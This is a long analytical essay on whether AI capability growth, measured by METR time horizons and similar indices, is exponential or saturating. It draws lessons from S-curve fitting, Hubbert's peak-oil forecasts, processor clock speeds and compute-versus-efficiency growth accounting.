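A logistic curve fitted too early tends to place the inflection point near the present. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted the curve as cases accumulated, and the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, around day 20. This happens because early estimates of the ceiling, L, tend towards twice the current level, and a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. A fitted inflection point in the recent past is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, because the method tends to produce one even when growth is still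 accelerating.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping was strong from the outset. They also recommend using outside knowledge of the process. In 500 trials, they estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points, all from before the inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

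### How large the error is

*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports 40,000 simulated fits that the forecaster Theodore Modis ran with Alain Debecker. When the data covered about half of the curve and each point had an error of about 10%, the estimated ceiling was accurate to within 20% at 95% confidence.

An error of 20% would be good enough for most purposes, but AI data don't meet the conditions for achieving it. METR's estimates of time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, far more than 10%. An analyst also can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling. Finally, the simulations use data that follow a logistic curve.

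Modis also found that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. To compensate, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even with this correction, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

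Modis wants a reason to expect an S-curve before fitting one, namely that something is multiplying and competing for a limited resource. In an epidemic, the infection multiplies and the limited resource is the people still susceptible to it. Anyone applying the method to AI should be able to identify the resource that is running out.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had said in 2025 that a sigmoid fitted to its earlier data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future.

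They also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. In their account, the capabilities of base models grew exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then flattened because further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning was a second technology, and new technologies often improve fastest just after their introduction. The combined growth looked like one exponential. Unless another breakthrough of similar size follows, they argued, growth will end when reasoning matures.

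Their formula multiplies the two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each a sigmoid function of the model's release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Fitting this to METR's results put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, which was then four months away.

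Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which n sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. If the spacing is α and x is time, the product grows like e^(nx) before time zero and levels off after the last inflection point. In between, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²)

They describe this middle stretch as exponential growth with a shrinking base. The growth rate, which is the slope of the logarithm, is n − x/α and falls steadily to zero. With four sigmoids, it is about 4 at first, then 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 as each technology matures. The theorem shows how growth can outlast any one technology, but only at a falling rate. METR's data instead show faster growth from 2024. The fitted formula can reproduce this speed-up because its reasoning term begins only with the first reasoning models.

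Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error in minutes. The right-hand column gives its square root, which is easier to interpret.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
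| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These figures are poor evidence about the shape of growth. The last formula can reproduce a single exponential almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero, so its best fit must be at least about as good as METR's. But it did eight times worse, because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to horizons in minutes. The single sigmoid was the only curve they fitted using the same measure as the comparison.

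Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fair. They also note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their formulas have more parameters than METR's, and that the decision to multiply the two technologies needs further support. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. A later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it they again say that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

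### Why the newest models decided the fit

Minimising squared error in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence over the fitted curve. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. A curve that is 20% too low misses the first by 1.7 minutes and the second by 35. Squared, the second miss counts about 400 times as much. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so both misses count equally.

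The logarithm suits these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR's interval for that version of GPT-4 runs from 4 to 16 minutes, and the one for GPT-5 from 68 to 281. Both extend about a factor of two above and below the estimate. A fit in minutes treats the two estimates as equally precise, although GPT-5's interval is almost 18 times as wide.

Fitting the sigmoid in minutes gives little weight to proportional errors on the early models. METR's figures for o3 and Grok 4, which came out on either side of 6 June 2025, imply that the sigmoid was at a little over 100 minutes on that date. Its ceiling must then be twice that, or about three and a half hours. To rise from a little over 100 minutes in June to about 173 by November, the curve has to be very steep, so it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute in March 2023, whereas METR had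 measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by more than a factor of five, but the error is only about 5 minutes, which hardly affects the fit.

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate also falls throughout. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. No single logistic curve can match that increase, whatever its ceiling.

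The verdict on the inflection point depended largely on one model. These are the gains around GPT-5 on METR's first set of tasks:

| From | To | Gain | Days | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) | GPT-5 (138) | 82 minutes | 164 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 (138) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173) | 35 minutes | 104 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 (138) | Claude Opus 4.5 (289) | 151 minutes | 109 | 1.4 |

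OpenAI released Codex-Max and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days apart. The horizon's daily gain had fallen, as it should after an inflection point, if Codex-Max is the final point, but had nearly tripled if Opus 4.5 is. The preprint's 15 models did not include Opus 4.5, although METR had published its figure on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The confidence intervals for Codex-Max (81 to 411 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (110 to 1,268 minutes) overlap so widely that neither result could have established a slowdown or an acceleration.

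METR doesn't fit logistic curves for a similar reason. It has seen no slowdown, and when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of where the curve levels off.

### How the forecasts turned out

Later models soon passed the sigmoid's ceiling of about three and a half hours. The table compares their horizons, taken from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with those projected from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes using METR's original seven-month doubling time.

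| Model | Date | METR's estimate | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 4.7 hours |

Part of the difference comes from METR's new set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 5.4 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice that, but Cotra reported that its interval started at 5.3 hours, so February's results were not quite conclusive. The result for Mythos Preview left little doubt. By November, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long.

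The seven-month exponential also did badly. For November 2026, a year after the last model in the fit, it gives a time horizon of about 10.5 hours. The sigmoid's failure is therefore evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't show that METR's original trend was right.

The formula with separate waves for base and reasoning is harder to judge. Ge and colleagues projected that it would stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. At a seven-month doubling time, the exponential would have reached only about 6.4 hours by then, a level that Opus 4.6 had probably passed in February. So the formula was too low even before its predicted plateau. Testing the claim that gains from reasoning would slow after June 2026 requires data from the months since. METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a slowdown but does not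 isolate those months. Epoch AI's index gives more direct evidence against a slowdown, because Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on it in November that was above the trend.

### Four curves that fit the same past

The failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out others with higher ceilings. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, tested four curves for how ability might change over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. Its ability scale is roughly logarithmic in task length, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The quadratic and power-law curves can bend upwards, in which case horizons grow faster than exponentially. The saturating curve is an S-curve in ability.

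The four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. But they disagree about when models will have a 50% chance of completing very long tasks:

| Ability over time | One-month tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
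| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

The intervals in each row depend on that row's shape being correct. Someone who isn't sure of the shape should have a much wider range, which for one-month tasks runs from March 2027 to never.

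The data also settled little about a fifth curve, on which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the analysis's starting assumption. Forecasts of runaway growth therefore face the same difficulty as forecasts of a plateau.

A METR researcher replied that the full record, back to GPT-2, would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four curves' scores differed by only about 3 points, and all four fitted poorly around a bend in the data in mid-2024. The scores come from leaving out single results, which tests whether a curve can fill small gaps in the record. That is easier than forecasting, and curves that are similar over the past data all do it well.

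The saturating curve has not failed yet, since a horizon of one working week is still short of a month. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from about 40 hours in November 2026, they will reach a month in mid-2027 (counting a month as about 170 working hours) or early 2028 (counting all 730 hours). Reaching a month would nearly rule out the saturating curve as fitted, but not one with a higher ceiling.

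### Successive S-curves

Even if every technology follows an S-curve, growth can stay exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. Modis describes a cascade in which each S-curve starts as the last one ends. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each improved and then reached a limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

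In an invented AI version, each new training method eventually lengthens the time horizon eightfold, or by three doublings. The gains from one method follow an S-curve, with almost half of them arriving in its peak year. The peaks of successive methods are a year apart, so the horizon gains three doublings a year in total. Now suppose that the method that peaks in year 4 is the last:

| Year | Doublings | Growth in the horizon |
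|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 8.0 times |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7.9 times |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.2 times |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |

The steady growth of the first three years gives almost no warning of the slowdown. An analyst in year 3 would have to know that no successor was on the way, and couldn't learn that from the record of past horizons. This is the strength of Ge and colleagues' argument, even if their dates turn out to be wrong.

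The opposite mistake is possible when technologies arrive further apart. According to Modis, succession is smoothest when a new curve is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. If equally large S-curves are spaced this way, growth drops to about 40% of its fastest pace between two peaks and then recovers. If the peaks were several years apart, observers could easily mistake the slow stretch for a plateau.

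### Betting on how long a trend will last

Alexander criticises Ge and colleagues for placing the bend so close to the date of their analysis, and compares their forecast with failed forecasts about solar power and birth rates. Alexander thinks someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should use Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

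The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the process at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years and a fraction u of its life is over, its total life is T/u. It will end within t more years if u is greater than T / (T + t). When every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of that is:

P = t / (T + t)

Alexander dates the era of rapid scaling from 2019, which makes T seven years. The rule then gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years, and a median forecast of seven more years. Even under these assumptions, the rule is only moderately reassuring, because it gives a 42% chance that the trend ends within five years.

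The result depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, change to the faster pace | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's wording supports the last row, since the median forecast should equal the time since the trend last changed shape, and both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index began growing faster in 2024. But the rows describe different events. The 22% is the chance that the whole run of rapid progress since 2019 ends, while the 50% is the chance that the faster pace of recent years ends, which could mean a return to the pace before 2024, a halt or another acceleration. A forecaster could therefore accept both numbers, and neither is the probability of a plateau.

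The rule's assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask whether AI has plateaued after a disappointing release or an unusually fast year. Sandberg and colleagues allow that a rule of this kind can help estimate an inflection date if the starting date is known, but they urge caution and cite a physicist's criticism of such a rule.

### Modelling the cause

Alexander regards Lindy's law as a last resort and prefers to forecast by understanding what produces the trend. An epidemiologist, for example, can estimate how fast a disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible. For AI, forecasters know a fair amount about the cost and construction of data centres, less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, and very little about why scaling laws hold.

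Knowing which resource will limit growth can give a much better estimate of when growth will slow than fitting a curve. Suppose developers use 5% of the available supply of an essential resource each year, and their use doubles annually. They will reach the limit in 4.3 years. If the supply is twice as large as estimated, they will reach it only one year later. But the calculation fails if developers find a substitute or learn to use less of the resource.

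Ge and colleagues did describe a cause, the maturing of base models and then of reasoning. But they estimated both dates from the horizons alone, without separately measuring how much further either technology could improve. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 from a more specific cause, the rising share of compute spent on reinforcement learning. The slowdown has not appeared yet, but the forecast period has more than a year left.

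A model of the cause can also predict an acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In a model where AI speeds up its own development, that range allows very different futures, so the forecast depends on a still very uncertain estimate.

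## Peak oil and other early predictions of saturation

Oil is a good test of whether knowing the limiting resource is enough to predict a peak. The amount in the ground is finite, producers have recorded their output for more than a century, and forecasters have been predicting a peak for decades.

### Hubbert's method

The best-known prediction came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who presented *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) at an oil industry meeting in Texas. US oil output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, and more slowly since. Hubbert argued that no finite resource can sustain exponential growth for long. Yearly output must start at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under its curve must equal the total amount that producers ever extract.

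By the start of 1956, US producers had extracted about 52.5 billion barrels of oil. Hubbert estimated that the total would eventually reach 150 billion. Output was still rising, but the remaining 97.5 billion barrels also had to last through a long decline as the fields emptied, so output could grow for only a few more years. Hubbert drew a curve by hand that peaked in about 1965. A second curve, which assumed a total of 200 billion barrels, peaked in about 1970.

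Hubbert later based the curves on a logistic equation, as Deming (2023) explains in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. If cumulative output, Q, follows a logistic curve, yearly output is:

P = aQ(1 − Q/U)

This is the earlier logistic equation in new letters, with a as the initial growth rate and the total that producers will ever recover, U, as the ceiling. Over time, P traces a symmetrical bell that peaks when producers have extracted half the total. The time left until the peak is:

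T = ln(U/Q − 1) / a

With Q at 52.5 billion barrels and a at 7%, roughly the value implied by output in 1955, the formula comes close to Hubbert's hand-drawn dates:

| Total recoverable oil | Years from January 1956 to the peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 150 billion barrels | 8.8 | Late 1964 |
| 200 billion barrels | 14.8 | Late 1970 |
| 300 billion barrels | 22.2 | Early 1978 |

Doubling the estimate of total recoverable oil from 150 to 300 billion barrels delays the predicted peak by only 13 years. For the world as a whole, Sorrell and Speirs (2009) report in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* that each extra billion barrels delays the peak of a simple logistic model by 4.7 days. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the total and still get the date roughly right, as long as output follows a single logistic curve.

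### Reading the total off a straight line

Hubbert later also estimated the total from the production data. Dividing the first equation by Q gives:

P/Q = a − (a/U)Q

If growth is logistic, plotting P/Q against Q gives a straight line that meets the horizontal axis at U. Take an invented region that produces 2.4 billion barrels in the year its cumulative output reaches 40 billion, a ratio of 6%. The estimated total then depends on how much it produces in the year its cumulative output reaches 80 billion:

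| Yearly output at 80 billion | Ratio | Estimated total | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 3.5% | 136 billion | Already past |
| 3.2 billion | 4.0% | 160 billion | Now |
| 3.6 billion | 4.5% | 200 billion | At 100 billion |
| 4.0 billion | 5.0% | 280 billion | At 140 billion |
| 4.8 billion | 6.0% | No limit | Never |

Raising the second output figure by a quarter, from 3.2 to 4.0 billion, flattens the slope and raises the estimated total by three quarters. Real analyses use more points, but the early ones scatter widely because cumulative output is still small. Later points scatter less, partly because cumulative output is by then so large that a good or bad year hardly changes the ratio, so a neat line is weaker evidence of logistic growth than it looks.

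### How the forecasts turned out

US oil output peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970, then fell to a low of 1.8 billion in 2008. After that, hydraulic fracturing and horizontal drilling let companies extract oil from shale and other dense rock, and output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. It reached 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion for the year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

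New regions don't explain the recovery. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) puts output in the lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii) at 11.3 million barrels a day, excluding the Gulf. That is about 4.1 billion barrels a year, more than the whole country produced in 1970. By 2021, cumulative US output had reached 239 billion barrels, well above the higher of Hubbert's two totals.

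Hubbert's world forecast was much less accurate. It assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* compares the forecast with BP's data, which include some liquids that Hubbert left out. World output passed the predicted maximum in 1966, cumulative output passed the assumed total in 2011, and yearly output was 35 billion barrels in 2016.

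The model still failed when refitted to data up to 2016. The straight-line method gave a total of 1,740 billion barrels, while fitting the logistic curve directly gave 1,922 billion and a peak in 2001. Cumulative output and proven reserves already added up to 3,130 billion, and yearly output was still rising 15 years after the predicted peak. Yet the logistic curve fit the data closely, with a typical error of about 20 billion barrels when cumulative output had reached 1,423 billion.

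Other predicted dates for a world peak also passed. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter said world oil output could probably rise for another six or eight years. In 1998 the oil analysts Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted a peak shortly after 2000. According to Deming, output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. Sandberg and colleagues chart a steady stream of such predictions, though not all of them came from fitted curves. Sorrell and Speirs calculated peak dates from 2009 to 2031 under different assumptions, so some forecasts are still open.

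Extrapolating the early exponential growth would have produced a far worse forecast. If US output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1955, it would have reached about 500 billion barrels in 2025, a hundred times the real figure.

### Why the method failed

The amount of recoverable oil depends on technology and price as well as geology. Hubbert's estimates covered oil that producers could extract with the methods of 1956, about a third of what was underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak but not to move the peak much. Companies leave oil in the ground when the price is too low to cover the cost of extracting it. In the two largest basins of the Permian region, the main US oil-producing area, companies reported average break-even prices of $63 and $69 a barrel in 2026. The EIA attributes the region's growth that year to a rise in the oil price from $65 to $84.

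Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* (2006) shows how much the total oil discovered can grow even in an old region. It applies Hubbert's method to California's San Joaquin Valley, using only the data available at different dates. By 1964 new discoveries had fallen to 5% of their 1941 peak, and the method gave a total of 8 to 9.5 billion barrels. With data up to 1982 it gave about 12 billion, but by 2000 companies had discovered 16 billion. Only 31 million of the 4.3 billion barrels added after 1982 came from new fields, and nearly all the rest came from giant fields found by 1911. The 1964 data implied output of 58 to 83 million barrels in 1980, but in 1982 the valley produced a record 245 million.

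The method also assumes a single cycle of growth and decline, but Hubbert's 1956 paper describes a counterexample. Oil output in Illinois peaked early in the century and declined for about 25 years. In 1937, companies began exploring with seismographs, which could locate oil beneath the glacial deposits that covered most of the state. By 1940 output had reached a second peak, about four times as high as the first. A curve fitted in 1930 would have matched past output well but missed most of the oil.

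Sorrell and Speirs tested the straight-line method on ten oil-producing regions and got consistent totals over time in only four. In one region, the points formed three successive lines. The first implied a total equal to 14% of what the region had produced by 2007, the second 67% and the third 559%. An analyst could not have predicted the second line from the data behind the first.

Even in regions with one clear peak, the output curve is rarely symmetrical. Sorrell and Speirs cite a study by Adam Brandt of 74 regions past their peak. In over 90% of them, output had risen faster than it later fell. The straight-line method underestimates total output for a curve with such a long tail. Output can also follow a symmetrical bell when the resource isn't exhausted. Pennsylvania's anthracite coal output followed one closely, but it fell because demand fell, and plenty of coal remained.

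The method kept its reputation partly because people remembered its success. The US National Academy of Sciences called it a "mathematical proof", according to Deming. But Hubbert's main estimate pointed to 1965. The famous date of 1970 came from his higher total, which included an extra 50 billion barrels that AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, describes as arbitrary. One success is also weak evidence when many people make forecasts. If 20 forecasters each picked a year at random from a 40-year period that contained the peak, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one came within two years of it.

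### What Hubbert got right

But Hubbert's forecast was much better than a random guess. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* calls his 1956 and 1962 forecasts for the US prescient, because they predicted a peak in the late 1960s or early 1970s and growing dependence on imported oil. For almost four decades, his forecasts were a better guide than the US Geological Survey's official estimate from the early 1960s, which put the total at 590 billion barrels and implied a peak close to 2000.

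The forecast arguably never failed on its own terms. It covered crude oil that existing methods could extract, roughly the conventional oil in the lower 48 states, and the later boom came mostly from shale. This is a fair reading of the 1956 paper, but it makes the forecast less useful, because anyone planning for US oil supplies in 2008 needed to know about all the oil, including what new methods would soon make extractable.

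Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, tested Hubbert's method on data from a simulation of the world's oil. The method could accurately estimate the total as early as 20 years before the peak, while estimates based on geological comparisons were too high. This result supports the method only to the extent that real production behaves like simulated production, and in the ten regions that Sorrell and Speirs examined, it often did not.

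### Solar power and birth rates

Forecasters can also predict a slowdown too early for years in a row. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes two examples. The International Energy Agency's annual outlooks kept projecting that the amount of solar power added each year would level off or even fall, but that amount kept growing. The United Nations kept projecting that the decline in birth rates in some countries would soon slow, but it mostly continued at the same pace.

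The consistent direction of the errors matters more than the errors themselves. If solar additions grow by 25% a year and a forecaster always expects them to stay flat, each five-year forecast will be too low by a factor of three. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, eight forecasts in a row would all be too low only once in 256 times. Overlapping forecasts aren't independent, but a run like that is still a good reason to suspect the method.

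Alexander picked both failed forecasts to make a point, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The UN was right that the decline in birth rates must end, since they can't fall below zero. Alexander thinks it may have ended in South Korea in 2025.

### Growth that did flatten

Air speed records and processor clock speeds did level off, and in both cases engineers could explain why. The official air speed record rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965. An SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976, which is still the record. Air friction heats an aircraft severely at such speeds, which made a faster successor too expensive to justify. The limit was economic as much as physical, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967.

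A few years without a new speed record would not have been enough to recognise the plateau. The SR-71 set its record in 1976, 11 years after the previous one, so a four-year gap in 1980 was unremarkable. The evidence for a plateau became strong only as the gap grew and no successor was under development.

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Over the next two decades their speed less than doubled, reaching 6.2 gigahertz in 2024, and only in short bursts.

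The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when switching is roughly:

power = C × V² × f

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. In each generation, engineers shrank transistors so that C and V both fell by about 30%, while f rose by 40%. Power per transistor halved, and because twice as many fitted on the same area, the chip ran no hotter. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current. With V fixed, the same shrink and the same rise in clock speed would leave power per transistor unchanged and double the heat per unit of area. Engineers could therefore calculate that clock speeds had to stop rising within a generation or two, and they did stop in the following years.

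Computers kept improving after clock speeds plateaued. Manufacturers continued to fit more transistors on each chip and used them for several processing cores instead of one faster core. Someone who tracked only clock speed would have been wrong to conclude that computing had stalled.

### Applying the lessons to AI

The main difference between oil and AI capability is that oil is a finite stock. Every barrel producers extract leaves one fewer in the ground, so cumulative output must approach a limit, even if nobody knows what it is. AI capability has no agreed limit, and building one capable model does not leave less capability for the next.

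Hubbert's straight-line method therefore does not work for an index such as ECI, whose zero point is arbitrary. Suppose an index gains 14 points in the year it stands at 140, and 12 in the year it stands at 154. The growth rates are 10% and 7.8%, and a straight line through them, plotted against the score, reaches zero at 203, the predicted ceiling. If the index's designers had set every score 100 points lower, the same models would have growth rates of 35% and 22%, and the predicted ceiling would be equivalent to 178 on the original scale. METR's time horizon does have a true zero, but its growth rate rose in 2024, so a line through the long-run data would slope upwards and give no ceiling.

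The problem of repeated cycles also applies to AI. A ceiling estimated from AI models before September 2024 would have left out reasoning models, just as a curve fitted to Illinois oil production in 1930 left out the oil later found with the seismograph. Anyone who predicts a limit should say whether it applies to current methods or to all methods, and if to all, explain why. The forecaster's earlier predictions, including any of rapid acceleration, are also worth checking for errors in the same direction.

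The history of clock speeds suggests that an early warning is convincing when a measured quantity, such as heat, must soon block the usual route to improvement and there is no practical substitute. Without such an explanation, the evidence has to come from several years of flat results.

The shale boom is also a poor reason to dismiss every claim of a plateau. US oil output recovered only after declining for 38 years. If AI progress stalled for even a quarter of that time before a new method revived it, people who called it a plateau would have been right for almost a decade.

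## Slower growth in inputs or lower returns to them

When AI progress slows, either developers are increasing their inputs more slowly or each increase improves their models by less. A company that is short of chips can speed up again once it gets more, but extra chips do little for a company that is getting low returns from them. The distinction also matters when progress speeds up, because a faster pace that depends on a burst of extra inputs may end when the burst does.

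### A simple growth account

Developers have two main inputs. One is training compute. The other is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that their methods get out of each unit of compute. A method that needs only a sixth of the compute for the same result is worth as much as six times the compute. If a capability index rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase, its yearly gain is:

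gain = R × (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

R is the return, in points per tenfold increase. The factors by which compute and efficiency grow in a year are c and a.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold. Together they grow by a factor of 30, or 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 powers of ten. If ECI rises by 14 points a year, the return is 14 / 1.48, or about 9.5 points per tenfold increase in the two combined. The next table shows the effect of halving the growth of each input, measured in powers of ten, and then of lowering the return instead.

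| | Compute | Efficiency | Points per tenfold increase | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 times | 6 times | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Compute growth halves | 2.2 times | 6 times | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Efficiency growth halves | 5 times | 2.4 times | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Returns fall by 24% | 5 times | 6 times | 7.2 | 10.7 |

On a chart of ECI against time, slower compute growth and lower returns produce the same line. They look different on a chart of ECI against effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency) with a logarithmic compute axis. If compute growth halves, each year's model is closer to the last one but stays on the old line. If returns fall, the horizontal distance between models stays the same but the line becomes less steep.

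Drawing that chart is difficult because nobody observes efficiency directly, and an analyst needs a separate estimate of the return to infer it. The simplest method, which counts any score above what a model's compute alone would predict as efficiency, puts every model on the line automatically, so a fall in returns looks like a fall in efficiency growth.

### Measuring returns and efficiency

Ho and colleagues got their estimate of the return from models that share a recipe. They used this formula:

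C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability score, F its training compute, k the return to compute and b the quality of its algorithms. Compute and algorithms improve together at the frontier, so comparing frontier models can't separate their effects on capability. Meta trained each of its Llama families in several sizes with the same methods and data, so the larger models' higher scores within a family should come from compute. Across three families, k averaged 0.168, or about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

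Ho and colleagues held k fixed, calculated b for each frontier model, and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. If compute had not grown, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual pace of 0.55.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on the family used to estimate k, the yearly efficiency gain could be anything from 1 (no gain) to 50 times. That range matters a great deal to anyone forecasting the effect of a compute slowdown, assuming again that compute grows fivefold and ECI by 14 points a year:

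| Yearly efficiency gain | Implied return per tenfold increase | Pace if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 7 points a year |
| 6 times | 9.5 points | 10.7 points a year |
| 50 times | 5.8 points | 12 points a year |

Epoch AI's scores for the Llama models suggest diminishing returns to training compute, but they are too uncertain to confirm this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about ten times as much compute to train as the 7-billion one and scored 15 points more. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times as much as the smallest but scored only 14 points more, or 8 points per tenfold increase. However, the 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121, and varying its score within that interval puts the return anywhere from about 4 to about 15 points. Ho and colleagues also found a low return for Llama 3.1 and were suspicious of the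 result because they could not explain it. If the low return is right, efficiency must have improved about twentyfold a year to account for progress at the frontier.

Outsiders usually don't know how much compute went into the models that now set records, either. Guesses about Claude Mythos Preview put it near 10²⁷ operations, roughly on the long-run trend, but they start from Anthropic's overall supply of chips. An error of a factor of three in such a guess would be equal to about 4.5 ECI points, or four months of progress. A single compute figure also leaves a lot out. When developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, for example, the small model's total doesn't include the large model's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way for that reason.

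### If compute growth slows

Frontier training compute is growing three- to fivefold a year by most estimates. Developers can't keep that up for long, even with cheaper hardware. If compute grows fivefold each year while the amount a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, the cost of the largest training run grows 3.6-fold. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about five and a half years.

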